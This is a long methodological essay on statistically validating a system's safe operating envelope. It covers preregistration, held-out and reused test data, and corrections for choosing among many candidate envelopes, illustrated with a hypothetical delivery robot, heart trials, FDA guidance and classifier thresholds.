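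A developer can still use PREP-Eval for an envelope test if it adds a stricter rule. After the first test run, any change to the system, the boundary, the definition of failure or the treatment of unusable cases ends that test. A developer who reports a revised analysis must also report the planned one, and only the planned one can support approval. PREP-Eval places pilot runs after registration and allows evaluators to adjust the protocol in response, so pilot runs should not count towards the result, and the developer should register the final protocol after the last pilot.

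Few AI developers seem to preregister their tests. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding request for a registration tool, reports that the Evaluation Cards project examined 635 benchmarks and found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of them. The applicant has an interest in a low figure. Carro and colleagues mention one exception, the UK AI Security Institute, which has said that it preregisters evaluations.

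### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence that registration changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers the 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that it found the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. It records whether each trial showed a significant benefit on its primary outcome, the main measure of success.

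| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Registration required researchers to declare their outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin think that earlier researchers could measure many things and report the most successful as the main result. They rejected several other explanations for the fall in positive results. New drugs did not face tougher comparisons, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Industry money, which 23 of the 25 later trials had received, would be expected to produce more positive results.

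The comparison still can't isolate the effect of registration. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. For instance, researchers may already have found the most effective heart drugs by then, and Kaplan and Irvin note that approvals of new ones had been falling since about 1998. Their definition of registration is also weak, because it requires an entry only before publication, not before data collection. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many were probably under way before they could register.

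The choice of outcome also changed, but this explains little of the fall. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to shift than deaths or heart attacks. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. A low success rate isn't unusual for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33, or 28%.

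Kaplan and Irvin also report that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, a figure that doesn't depend on comparing two periods. If the researchers had been free to switch outcomes after seeing the data, almost half of these trials could have reported a success. The figure doesn't show how often earlier researchers did switch. A robot developer has similar freedom if the test plan doesn't define failure, since counting collisions, near misses or interventions by attendants may each give a different result.

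Similarly, preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, according to Vaccaro. But researchers usually choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful or study less certain ideas.

### Late, vague and private plans

A plan written after seeing the data proves nothing, however precise it is. Carro and colleagues illustrate their form with a published study in which researchers searched for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. The completed form gives a success criterion of more than 70% false statements, and the result was 74%. But the researchers had not registered a plan. Carro and colleagues filled in the form from the finished paper, as they openly state, and mean it only as an illustration. A reader who saw only the form would take the criterion for a prediction that came true.

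A date stamp shows when someone filed a plan, but not what they had already seen. For research that uses language models, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the experiment and a list of eligible models, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried in advance. Similarly, a robot developer can use only runs that take place after registration. Carro and colleagues add that outside feedback on a public plan discourages people from registering finished work, because a reviewer may ask for a change they can no longer make.

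A vague plan, such as one to test a robot "in normal weather", leaves the developer free to choose the details later. Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number seen earlier. The simulation tested language models under 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices, such as the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A plan "to test whether language models show anchoring" would have permitted any of these conclusions.

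Developers may want to keep a plan private to protect trade secrets, and PREP-Eval allows it. One compromise is to publish a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the text would produce a different code, so when the developer later releases the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the test was fair. A developer could also file hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that worked, so a registry should show every hash each developer files.

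*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a similar problem at a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish their test materials if that is safe, and otherwise show them to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If they can do neither, they may mention the result as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The same rule would suit a private plan. If a regulator or independent reviewer held a copy before the test, the plan can support a safety claim that names whoever held it. If only the developer had the plan, outsiders have no more reason to trust the result than if there had been no plan.

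### A plan for the delivery robot

In the running example, each of the 40 conditions could combine a surface (pavement or grass), wet or dry ground, daylight or dusk, and one of five speed settings. The table shows a plan, with invented details, for the envelope of five conditions with no failures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inside the envelope, the robot fails on fewer than 1% of runs. |
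| System | Software 4.2.1, the March map, and camera model C. No updates during the test. |
| Envelope | Dry pavement in daylight at 3 or 5 km/h; wet pavement in daylight at 4 km/h; wet pavement at dusk at 6 km/h; dry grass at dusk at 2 km/h. Everything else is outside. |
| Membership rule | An attendant records the surface, ground moisture, brightness and speed setting at departure. Ground is wet from 0.2 mm of water. Daylight starts at 1,000 lux and dusk covers 10 to 999 lux. A missing reading, or one within the sensor's margin of error of a limit, puts the run outside. |
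| Reasons for exclusions | The robot failed at least once in 50 runs in each of the other 35 conditions. The developer knows of no physical reason why 4 km/h should be riskier than 3 or 5 on dry pavement. |
| Coverage | 14% of the deliveries forecast for the first year. |
| Earlier candidates | Any subset of the 40 conditions. The 2,000 earlier runs don't count. |
| Failure | The robot hits a person, animal or object, tips over, leaves its route, or needs an attendant to stop it. Two people from outside the company decide from video. |
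| Sampling | Random selection from all orders inside the envelope from 1 June, on at least 20 robots, with an attendant beside each. |
| Size and pass mark | 500 runs. The robot passes with no failures or one. |
| Stopping rule | The test ends at the second failure or after 500 runs. No early approval. |
| Unusable runs | A run with missing video or logs after departure counts as a failure. The next selected order replaces one cancelled before departure. |
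| After a fail | No approval. The developer publishes the result and may use the runs to redraw the envelope, but any further test needs a changed system or envelope, a new plan and new runs. |
| Registration | Public, on 20 May. |

If the runs are independent, a robot that fails on 1% of them has a 4.0% chance of passing, which is within the usual 5% limit. A robot that fails on 0.1% has a 91% chance. The robot in the example has a true failure rate of 4% in every condition, so its chance of passing is less than one in 30 million. Its second failure will come after about 50 runs on average. If the conditions had differed, as in the version where selection cut the failure rate to about 1.25%, the robot would still pass only 1.4% of the time, because 1.25% is above the tolerated rate.

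## Testing the envelope on data that played no part in drawing it

The delivery robot's plan requires 500 new runs and allows one failure. The calculation behind those figures assumes that the runs are independent of each other and of the data that shaped the envelope. Both assumptions often fail, but the developer can do more to make them hold than to change the arithmetic.

### How many runs a test needs

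Suppose the developer must show that the robot fails on at most 1% of runs inside the envelope. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be 0.99^n. The developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, or 299 whole runs. A robot with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance of passing.

If the test allows up to c failures, the developer adds up the chances of 0, 1 and so on up to c failures, and finds the smallest n for which

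∑ₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(n−k) ≤ 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n runs fail. Allowing one failure requires 473 runs, and allowing two requires 628. The plan's 500 runs leave a small margin over the 473.

All three tests approve a 1% robot about 5% of the time, but they treat safer robots very differently.

| Test | Passes if true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
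|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, no failures | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 runs, at most one | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 runs, at most two | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |

The shortest test saves runs but is too strict. A robot that fails on 0.2% of runs is five times as safe as it needs to be, yet it has a 45% chance of being rejected. Its developer will then be tempted to explain the failure away. The longest test adds 329 runs and reduces that chance to 13%. A robot that fails on 0.5% of runs is more likely than not to fail each of the three tests in the table, so a developer needs a system with a failure rate well below the limit before testing it.

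The developer has to pick a row in advance. A developer who starts with 299 runs, extends to 473 after one failure and to 628 after two would have about a 9% chance of approving a robot that fails on 1% of runs, unless the plan corrects for the extra chances to pass.

Lower limits require proportionally more data. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and 0.01% takes 29,956. Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards these totals. If the failure is a missed cancer and one patient in 100 has cancer, a test needs about 30,000 patients to include 299 cancers. In its guidance on computer-assisted detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA therefore lets makers add diseased cases and cases that clinicians are known to find hard. The FDA considers it inappropriate to choose cases by how the software performed on them.

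### Runs that share a cause

Ten deliveries by one robot on one morning share the same camera, the same smear on its lens and the same attendant. If one run fails, the others are more likely to fail too, so together they give less information than ten unrelated runs. When runs come in groups of m, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs in a group are no more alike than runs in different groups, and 1 if a group always succeeds or fails together. With 628 runs in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the runs are worth about 330.

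A developer who treats runs from the same group as independent will approve dangerous systems too often. If failure rates vary between groups according to a beta distribution, a common model, a robot that fails on 1% of runs has a 12% chance of passing the 628-run test, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. The developer would need about 1,190 grouped runs to get as much information as 628 independent runs provide.

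The robot's plan has this weakness because it requires at least 20 robots, which could mean 25 runs each. If the correlation between runs on the same robot were 0.1, those 500 runs would provide only as much information as 147 independent runs. Spreading them over 250 robots, with two runs each, would raise that to 455. With 20 robots, the correlation would have to be below about 0.002 for the test to keep its 5% error rate. The correlation can't be measured from a test likely to produce only a failure or two, but the 80 failures in the earlier 2,000 runs could give a rough estimate if the logs show which robot made each run and when.

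### Getting away from the old data

Suppose all the old runs on dry pavement in daylight took place on one smooth, quiet street. The robot did well in that condition partly because of the street, so new runs there will probably go well too. They would benefit from the same luck that put the condition inside the envelope. The developer needs to test on other streets and later dates, with other robots and attendants. For a medical device, the equivalents are other hospitals, patients, scanners and operators.

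Overlap with old data is easy to miss. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited the images from a 2024 contest to recognise abnormalities in pictures taken by a swallowed camera. The organisers had removed duplicates and randomly put 70% of the images in a training set and 30% in a validation set. The largest source contributed frames from 41 recordings, all of which had frames in both sets. For a typical validation frame from this source, the frame immediately before or after it in the video was in the training set. The audit also found 216 groups of identical files with copies in both sets, and comparing filenames would have missed 45 of these groups.

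Models trained on the full training set recognised 82.5% of validation images correctly, averaged over the models and ten classes. In a separate experiment, models trained on the same set scored 28.0% on the contest's official test, whose images came from an Indian medical institute that had supplied less than 1% of the validation images. The gap can't be attributed to the overlap alone, because the patients, equipment and mix of images may also have differed. But a hospital that relied on the 82.5% figure could have been badly misled.

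The same audit shows how much a test result can depend on where the cases come from. When Choi and colleagues left the largest source out of training, the score on the full validation set fell to 61.2%, but the score on validation images from the other sources alone rose by 1.4 percentage points. The test cases therefore have to resemble the cases that occur in operation inside the envelope, in about the same proportions. The FDA suggests collecting consecutive cases that meet the entry criteria at each site, which prevents staff from choosing among them.

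### Random, by-site and by-date splits

A developer who already has a large body of data can set part of it aside before drawing anything. Assigning each run at random is the simplest way to split the data, and it gives both parts a similar mix of conditions, but it also puts neighbouring runs, or neighbouring video frames, in both parts. Stratifying the split, so that each part has the same share of failures, doesn't help. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, notes that stratification does not make the two parts independent when the data come in groups. The developer should at least assign whole groups to one part or the other, such as all the runs of one robot or all the images of one patient. Even then, the test only estimates how the system would do on new data like the data already collected.

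Splitting by site is a harder test. The developer draws the envelope from some cities and tests it in others, which is the right approach if the robot is going to new cities. But developers seldom have many sites. If the developer picks three new cities at random and the robot proves safe in all three, as many as 63% of cities could still be unsafe for it, because the robot would then still prove safe in all three about 5% of the time. A thousand more runs in the same three cities wouldn't lower that figure, but finding the robot safe in ten randomly chosen cities would lower it to 26%.

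For a robot that will keep working in the same place, splitting the data by date best matches actual use. Drawing the envelope from runs before 1 June and testing it on later ones means the test includes new customers, worn tyres and roadworks. But it may cover only one season, and a test from June to August would include few wet leaves.

Later data may also be easier than the data used to draw the envelope. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, 2026) describes a model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when both the model and its test set are updated. The old model is then scored on the new test set as well. If it also gets 0.8, the new test set is easier and the model hasn't improved. The robot's developer could make a similar check by adding some attended runs in conditions outside the envelope and leaving them out of the result. If those runs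 now have almost no failures too, the streets or the season have probably become easier.

The strongest design combines new sites with later dates. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) acknowledges that it falls short of this. The researchers excluded the held-out patients from every step of model fitting, but they had seen those patients' diagnoses during earlier development. They therefore call their results internal and say confirmation would require freezing the whole procedure and applying it once to a new hospital, a new period or newly recruited patients.

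### Drawing and testing within one trial

When new data are very expensive, a single trial can be used both to draw the envelope and to test it. Many cancer drugs help only some patients, and researchers often can't tell which patients before the main trial begins. In 2005, Boris Freidlin and Richard Simon proposed the adaptive signature design, which uses a single trial for both purposes. Freidlin, Jiang and Simon explain and improve the method in *The Cross-Validated Adaptive Signature Design* (2010).

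The trial assigns patients at random to the new or the standard treatment. At the end, researchers compare the treatments in all patients, at a significance level of, say, 4%. If the new treatment does better, they recommend it for everyone. If not, they use half of the patients to develop a signature, which is a rule that predicts from gene activity who will benefit. They then compare the treatments among the patients in the other half whom the signature selects, at a level of 1%. A treatment that helps nobody has at most a 4% chance of passing the first comparison and 1% of passing the second, so its total chance of success is at most 5%. Freidlin and colleagues suggest assigning half to four fifths of this 5% to the overall comparison, depending on how strongly earlier evidence points to a subgroup.

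Splitting the patients greatly reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real benefit. Freidlin and colleagues simulated trials of 400 patients in which 10% were sensitive to the drug and 25% of the rest responded regardless of treatment.

| Response of sensitive patients to the drug | Conventional trial | Adaptive signature design | Cross-validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 61% | 91% |
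| 70% | 18% | 19% | 45% |

The figures are the shares of simulated trials that found a benefit, either overall or in the selected patients. In the second row, the original design barely outperforms a conventional trial because the half used for testing contains only about 20 sensitive patients, split between two treatments.

The cross-validated version uses the patients more efficiently. It divides them into ten parts, develops a signature on nine, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until every patient has been classified by a signature developed without them. But each patient helps to build the signatures that classify the others, so an ordinary significance test doesn't work. The researchers instead shuffle the treatment labels many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, and count how often chance produces an equally good result. They also measured the bias from developing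 a signature and estimating its benefit on the same patients. In the setting of the second row, the drug appeared to raise the response rate among selected patients by 69 percentage points, when the true figure was 49.

The robot's developer could have divided the original 2,000 runs this way. About 14 of the 40 conditions would have had no failures in their first 25 runs, leaving 350 second-half runs inside the envelope. With a true failure rate of 4%, those runs would have contained about 14 failures, and the developer would have rejected the envelope before anyone relied on it. A good robot might not have passed either. If the developer reserves 4 percentage points of the 5% error allowance for a test of all 40 conditions, the envelope has to pass at the remaining 1%, which takes 459 clean runs. A developer who never expected the robot to be safe everywhere can omit the overall test and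 give the envelope the full 5%, which takes 299 clean runs, provided that the plan says so before anyone looks at the results.

The tutorial *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) still presents the adaptive signature design as the link between an exploratory subgroup and a confirmed one. When the design is applied to envelopes, its weakness is that both halves of the data come from the same streets, robots and months. Freidlin and colleagues count both of their versions of the design as internal validation and also see value in an external test.

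### Using a test set more than once

Held-out data lose their value once a team uses the results to draw a new boundary. *A Methodology for Evaluating RAG Systems* (2024), which concerns language models that look up documents before answering, requires a team to make a new held-out test set if it refines the system after using the old one.

The temptation to test an envelope on the same data used to draw it is greatest when recorded data can be reused. A program that reads scans can process the same scans again in minutes, while labeling new ones may require a biopsy or several experts for each scan. Recorded robot runs are less reusable because new software would steer differently, so the old runs can't show how it would have performed.

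The FDA acknowledges this difficulty in its guidance on computer-assisted detection, which dates from 2012 and was reissued in 2022. It prefers newly acquired cases, since software can become tuned to a test set that developers use repeatedly, even if nobody intends it. A maker that wants to reuse cases should show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. The FDA recommends several controls:

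- Staff draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, and retire cases from outdated equipment.
- Each case has a small, fixed limit on how often it can be used.
- A firewall keeps the cases from everyone outside the assessment team, above all from the software's developers, who receive only summary results.
- A log records who used the data, when, under what test conditions and with what summary results, including results that the maker never reported to the agency.

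The companion guidance, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies in which doctors read images with the software's help. Doctors can learn the test cases too, so it says each study should use new readers. If the maker has changed only how the software's marks look and has not retrained the algorithm, new readers may be enough to justify reusing the old cases.

A maker that reuses cases should also report results separately for the reused and the new ones. Suppose software makes no errors on 400 reused cases and four on 100 new ones. The overall error rate of 0.8% looks acceptable. But if the software were equally good on both sets, all four errors would fall among the new cases only about once in 650 tests, so the software has probably become tuned to the old cases.

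These recommendations aren't binding, and they don't specify how many uses are too many. Summary results still pass through the firewall, and a developer can learn from them.

### Limiting what the developer learns

Two lines of research address that leak. The first began with Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), whose *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* showed how much damage reusing held-out data can do. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes, labelled each record by a coin toss so that no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time, and held out half of the records. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half.

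Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst works freely on the training data and uses the program to check an average, such as a failure rate. If the training and held-out averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

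Thresholdout is of little use for testing an envelope, because its tolerances are too wide. At the experiment's threshold of four percentage points, it would usually report a failure rate of 0% for a robot that had no failures in the old runs but failed on 3% of held-out runs. By the paper's theorem, checking ten rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes more than 100 million runs, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, but the looser settings in their experiment lack its guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposed releasing only a yes or no for each hypothesis.

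In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of them from the FDA, adapted the yes-or-no approach to the small test sets common in medicine. A developer submits a series of modified algorithms and learns only whether each is approved. Each submission can depend on the earlier answers, so there is one possible first submission, two possible second submissions and four possible third submissions, for a total of 2^T − 1 possible algorithms over T tests. The procedure limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of approving at least one unacceptable algorithm, across all of them. The simplest correction divides the error allowance equally among them, which makes each test extremely strict. Feng and colleagues make the tests less strict by passing the allowance of each approved algorithm on to later tests and by accounting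 for the tendency of successive versions to make the same errors.

In the first simulation, a developer tried 50 changes to an algorithm on the same 100 test cases. The original algorithm was already the best possible, so every change made it worse.

| | Each change tested at 10%, no correction | Corrected procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving at least one bad change | 75% | No more than about 10% |

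The uncorrected tests also indicated that the algorithm had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), although it had actually got worse by 0.025 on average. This developer, too, learned only whether the algorithm passed or failed, so limiting what developers learn isn't enough without the correction.

A second simulation measured how much the procedures hindered honest developers, whose changes were mostly improvements. With 800 test cases and 15 tests, an average of two changes were approved under the simplest correction and 5.5 under the best of the new procedures. Feng and colleagues also used 500 intensive-care admissions to test updates to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller.

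The correction can be much milder for an envelope. A developer who stops at the first approval tries again only after a failure, so three attempts involve three possible envelopes instead of seven. Dividing the 5% by three raises the number of clean runs each envelope needs from 299 to 408. This works only if the developer learns that the envelope failed and nothing else, not even the number of failures. An outside laboratory with a sealed set of scans could arrange that, but it would be much harder with robots, whose attendants see every collision.

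### When the test fails

Suppose the robot's second failure comes on run 50, about when one would expect it. Under the plan, the test ends without approval. Because the developer fixed the boundary and the stopping rule in advance, the 50 runs still support a weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails on no more than 9.3% of runs inside the envelope. That figure may help in deciding whether attendants must stay, but it doesn't justify raising the tolerated rate.

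Next, the developer should find out why the robot failed. The cause may be a fault in the system, an error in the membership rule, or an envelope that was never safer than the conditions outside it. The failed runs can help the developer identify the cause and draw a new boundary.

Testing a new boundary on the same runs used to draw it would bring back the original problem. Suppose the developer had completed all 500 runs and recorded about 20 failures. Splitting each of the five conditions into ten by district and time of day gives 50 conditions with ten runs each. At a true failure rate of 4%, about 33 of them will have no failures by chance. An envelope made from those 33 has about 330 runs without a failure, which is enough to pass the 299-run test and gives an upper confidence bound of 0.9%, even though the robot still fails on 4% of runs.

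A developer who removes only one of the five conditions may want to keep the runs from the other four. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for programs that pick out high-risk patients. When an old and a new version flag the same patient, the patient would receive the same care under either, so a trial of the new version can reuse that patient's data from the old trial. In a simulated series of breast-screening trials, this reduced the number of patients needed by 46.6%. The paper's checklist requires the two trials to match in their patients, outcomes, treatments and use of the software. For an envelope, the old outcomes must also have had no influence on the new boundary. After a failed test they almost always have, because the four remaining conditions are the ones that happened to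 do well, so their runs have to be repeated.

A developer who expects to need two attempts can keep the overall error rate at 5% by setting a 2.5% error rate for each attempt in the first plan. Each attempt then requires 368 clean runs instead of 299.

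## What can be claimed when the same data drew the envelope

When new runs are too slow or expensive to collect, the developer can still calculate a valid upper confidence bound from the results used to draw the envelope, but the calculation has to account for every envelope those results could have led to.

### One bound for every candidate

The developer calculates a bound for every candidate envelope, not only the chosen one, and makes each bound conservative enough that all of them are probably right at once. With M candidates, the developer allows each bound a 5%/M chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is then at most M × 5%/M = 5%, however much the candidates overlap. So there is at least a 95% chance that every bound is right, including the one for the chosen envelope, whatever the reason for choosing it.

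For an envelope with n runs and no failures, this gives an upper bound of

1 − (0.05/M)^(1/n)

The delivery robot had 250 clean runs in its five failure-free conditions, although its true failure rate was 4% everywhere.

| What the developer could have chosen | Candidates | 95% upper bound from 250 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| One envelope, fixed in advance | 1 | 1.2% |
| One of 40 envelopes listed in advance | 40 | 2.6% |
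| Any combination of surface, ground and light, with one unbroken range of speeds | 405 | 3.5% |
| Any five of the 40 conditions | 658,008 | 6.3% |
| Any subset of the 40 conditions | about 1.1 trillion | 11.6% |

The bound rises slowly with the number of candidates, M, because it depends on the logarithm of M. Raising M from 40 to a trillion multiplies the bound by only 4.4. The bound that applies here is 11.6%, because the developer kept whichever conditions had no failures, and that rule could have produced any subset. The 6.3% bound would apply only if the developer had decided beforehand to keep exactly five conditions.

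The developer can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as the division doesn't depend on the results. For example, the developer can give each size of envelope, from one condition to 40, an equal share and then split that share among the envelopes of that size. This lowers the bound for the five conditions from 11.6% to 7.7%.

A developer cannot justify the 2.6% bound by writing a list of 40 envelopes after the test and including the five clean conditions as one of them. The true rate is 4%, so the bound would be wrong. Had the developer listed 40 envelopes of five conditions each in advance, the chance of any envelope completing its 250 runs without a failure would have been at most 1 in 680. But at least five of the 40 conditions come out clean about 61% of the time, and a list written afterwards can always include them. A list written in advance would contain envelopes such as "dry pavement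 in daylight at any speed", and would be unlikely to include one that allows wet pavement at dusk at 6 km/h but not at 5.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

Some envelopes depend on a single number. An image classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and the developer can let it answer only above some threshold and pass the other images to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm for choosing the threshold, called selection with guaranteed risk. It takes a target error rate, an allowed chance δ that the true error rate exceeds the target, and m labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on.

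1. Sort the examples by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the examples at or above the threshold, a, and the errors among them, e. Find the upper bound b that solves ∑ⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(a, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(a−j) = δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If b is below the target, move the threshold halfway down the remaining range, so that the program answers more often. Otherwise, move it halfway up.
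4. After k rounds, report the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 rounds, so the algorithm divides δ by 13 instead of 5,000. This is enough if a higher threshold always means a lower error rate, because only one sequence of thresholds can then lead to the search's first wrong approval, and that sequence has at most 13 steps where it could occur. If the error rate goes up and down as the threshold rises, different results could send the search to different thresholds, and the safe choice is to divide by 5,000.

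Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with δ at 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered on 79% of 5,000 further images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Of the 5,000 examples used to choose the threshold, it had accepted 3,911, with 31 errors. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but its own formula gives about 1.5% for those numbers. The data therefore don't establish a 1% error rate with 99.9% confidence, though the threshold may well be a good one. The paper's best-known result, a guaranteed 2% error rate on the much larger ImageNet collection, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the program's top five. It comes from the same procedure, so someone should recalculate the bound before relying on it.

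In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extend the approach to any settings a developer can adjust, including several at once, without assuming that stricter settings are safer.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data, which are the labelled data used to choose among them.
2. For each candidate, calculate a p-value. For simple counts of failures, this can be the probability of seeing so few if the true failure rate were exactly at the tolerated limit.
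3. Apply a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, such as approving only candidates with a p-value of at most δ/M.
4. Pick any approved candidate.

The developer can reuse the same data in the last step, for example to find the approved candidate with the greatest coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the approved candidates are acceptable, so the same guarantee holds for whichever one the developer chooses.

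Dividing δ by M makes each test much stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar. Angelopoulos and colleagues often prefer fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer orders the candidates beforehand, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The developer doesn't need to divide δ because the first wrong approval can happen only at the first unacceptable candidate in the sequence, which is tested once.

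In this example, which uses invented results, the tolerated failure rate is 2%. The developer decides in advance to start with dry pavement, then add dry grass, then wet pavement, all in daylight.

| Envelope | Runs | Failures | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement in daylight | 250 | 1 | 3.9% | Approved |
| Dry grass added | 500 | 4 | 2.8% | Approved |
| Wet pavement added | 750 | 15 | 57% | Not approved, test ends |

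The developer can use the envelope with dry pavement and dry grass. Dividing the 5% equally among the three envelopes would have lowered the p-value limit to 1.7% and approved none of them. In a fixed sequence, however, one bad early result ends the test. Two failures in the first 250 runs would have raised the p-value to 12% and left the developer with no approved envelope. The developer can reduce this risk by starting at several points in the sequence and dividing the 5% among them.

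*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how much correcting for many candidates can raise an error bound. Gogulapati trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 93% of test images, and fixed 315 rules for when to accept its answers, combining five kinds of confidence score, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. Each bound had a 5%/315 chance of being too low. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the rule with the greatest test coverage accepted answers for 846 of the calibration images, 15 of which were wrong. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% if it had been the only candidate. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.82% of the answers, and 2.05% of those were wrong.

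The correction mattered more with less data. With 250 calibration images, no rule could meet the 5% target unless it accepted at least 171 of them without an error. Three of the five scores had a threshold that met this condition, with test coverage of about 71%. The other two, which used the distance between an image and typical members of its class, had none. The study covers one trained model and one set of images, and it includes no test on images that differ from the calibration set.

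Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies a weaker guarantee that needs less correction. The developer takes the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration data. On average over possible calibration sets, the result can exceed the target by at most an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed. That movement is usually small if the model ranks its own errors well. But a safety case concerns one system calibrated on one set of data, and a guarantee about the average allows some calibration sets to give much worse results. A bound that holds with 95% probability is therefore more useful for a safety case.

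### Safe on average or safe everywhere

The bounds so far limit the average failure rate inside an envelope. Suppose the robot does 90% of its runs on dry ground, where it fails 0.5% of the time, and 10% on wet ground, where it fails 5% of the time. Its average failure rate is 0.95%, so it is true to claim "at most 1% inside the envelope" but false to claim "at most 1% in every condition inside the envelope". A customer who orders only on wet days has five times the stated risk. In a rainy month when half the runs are on wet ground, the average rises to 2.75%, which makes the first claim false too.

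A guarantee that holds for every condition still holds when the mix of conditions changes. In their paper on clinical trials, Müller and colleagues point out that the patients in the trial therefore don't have to be representative of those treated later, but patients with the same recorded characteristics must still respond in the same way. The guarantee also covers only recorded characteristics, so it could hold for "wet ground" as a whole and fail on wet leaves.

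For the robot, the stronger guarantee raises the bound only slightly. If each of the 40 conditions is allowed a 5%/40 chance of error, 50 clean runs in a condition support an upper bound of 12.5% on its failure rate. This bound holds in all five failure-free conditions at once, while the bound on their average is 11.6%. Both bounds are too high to be useful. To bring the bound down to 1% in every condition of the envelope, the developer would need 666 clean runs in each.

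### Regions in a continuous space

Rainfall, brightness and speed vary continuously, so a developer can't test every possible value. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth's *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) looks for a region where the expected outcome meets a target at every point. For the robot, the outcome could be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure, with a target of 0.99.

Their algorithm covers the space of conditions with small cubes, or squares if there are two variables. For each cube, it calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the success rate is below the target somewhere inside. It then applies Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, where N is the number of cubes and α is the allowed error rate. It approves cubes in this order until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Finally, it chooses the region of a permitted shape,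 such as a box, that fits inside the approved cubes and contains the most observed cases.

The p-values depend on a known limit to how quickly performance can change from one point to another. Reeve and colleagues prove that an assumption of this kind is necessary. If the developer knows that performance changes gradually but not how steep the change could be, any method with a 5% error rate must return an empty region at least 95% of the time, no matter how many runs there are or how good the system is. A method that ignored the data, approving everything 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, would do just as well.

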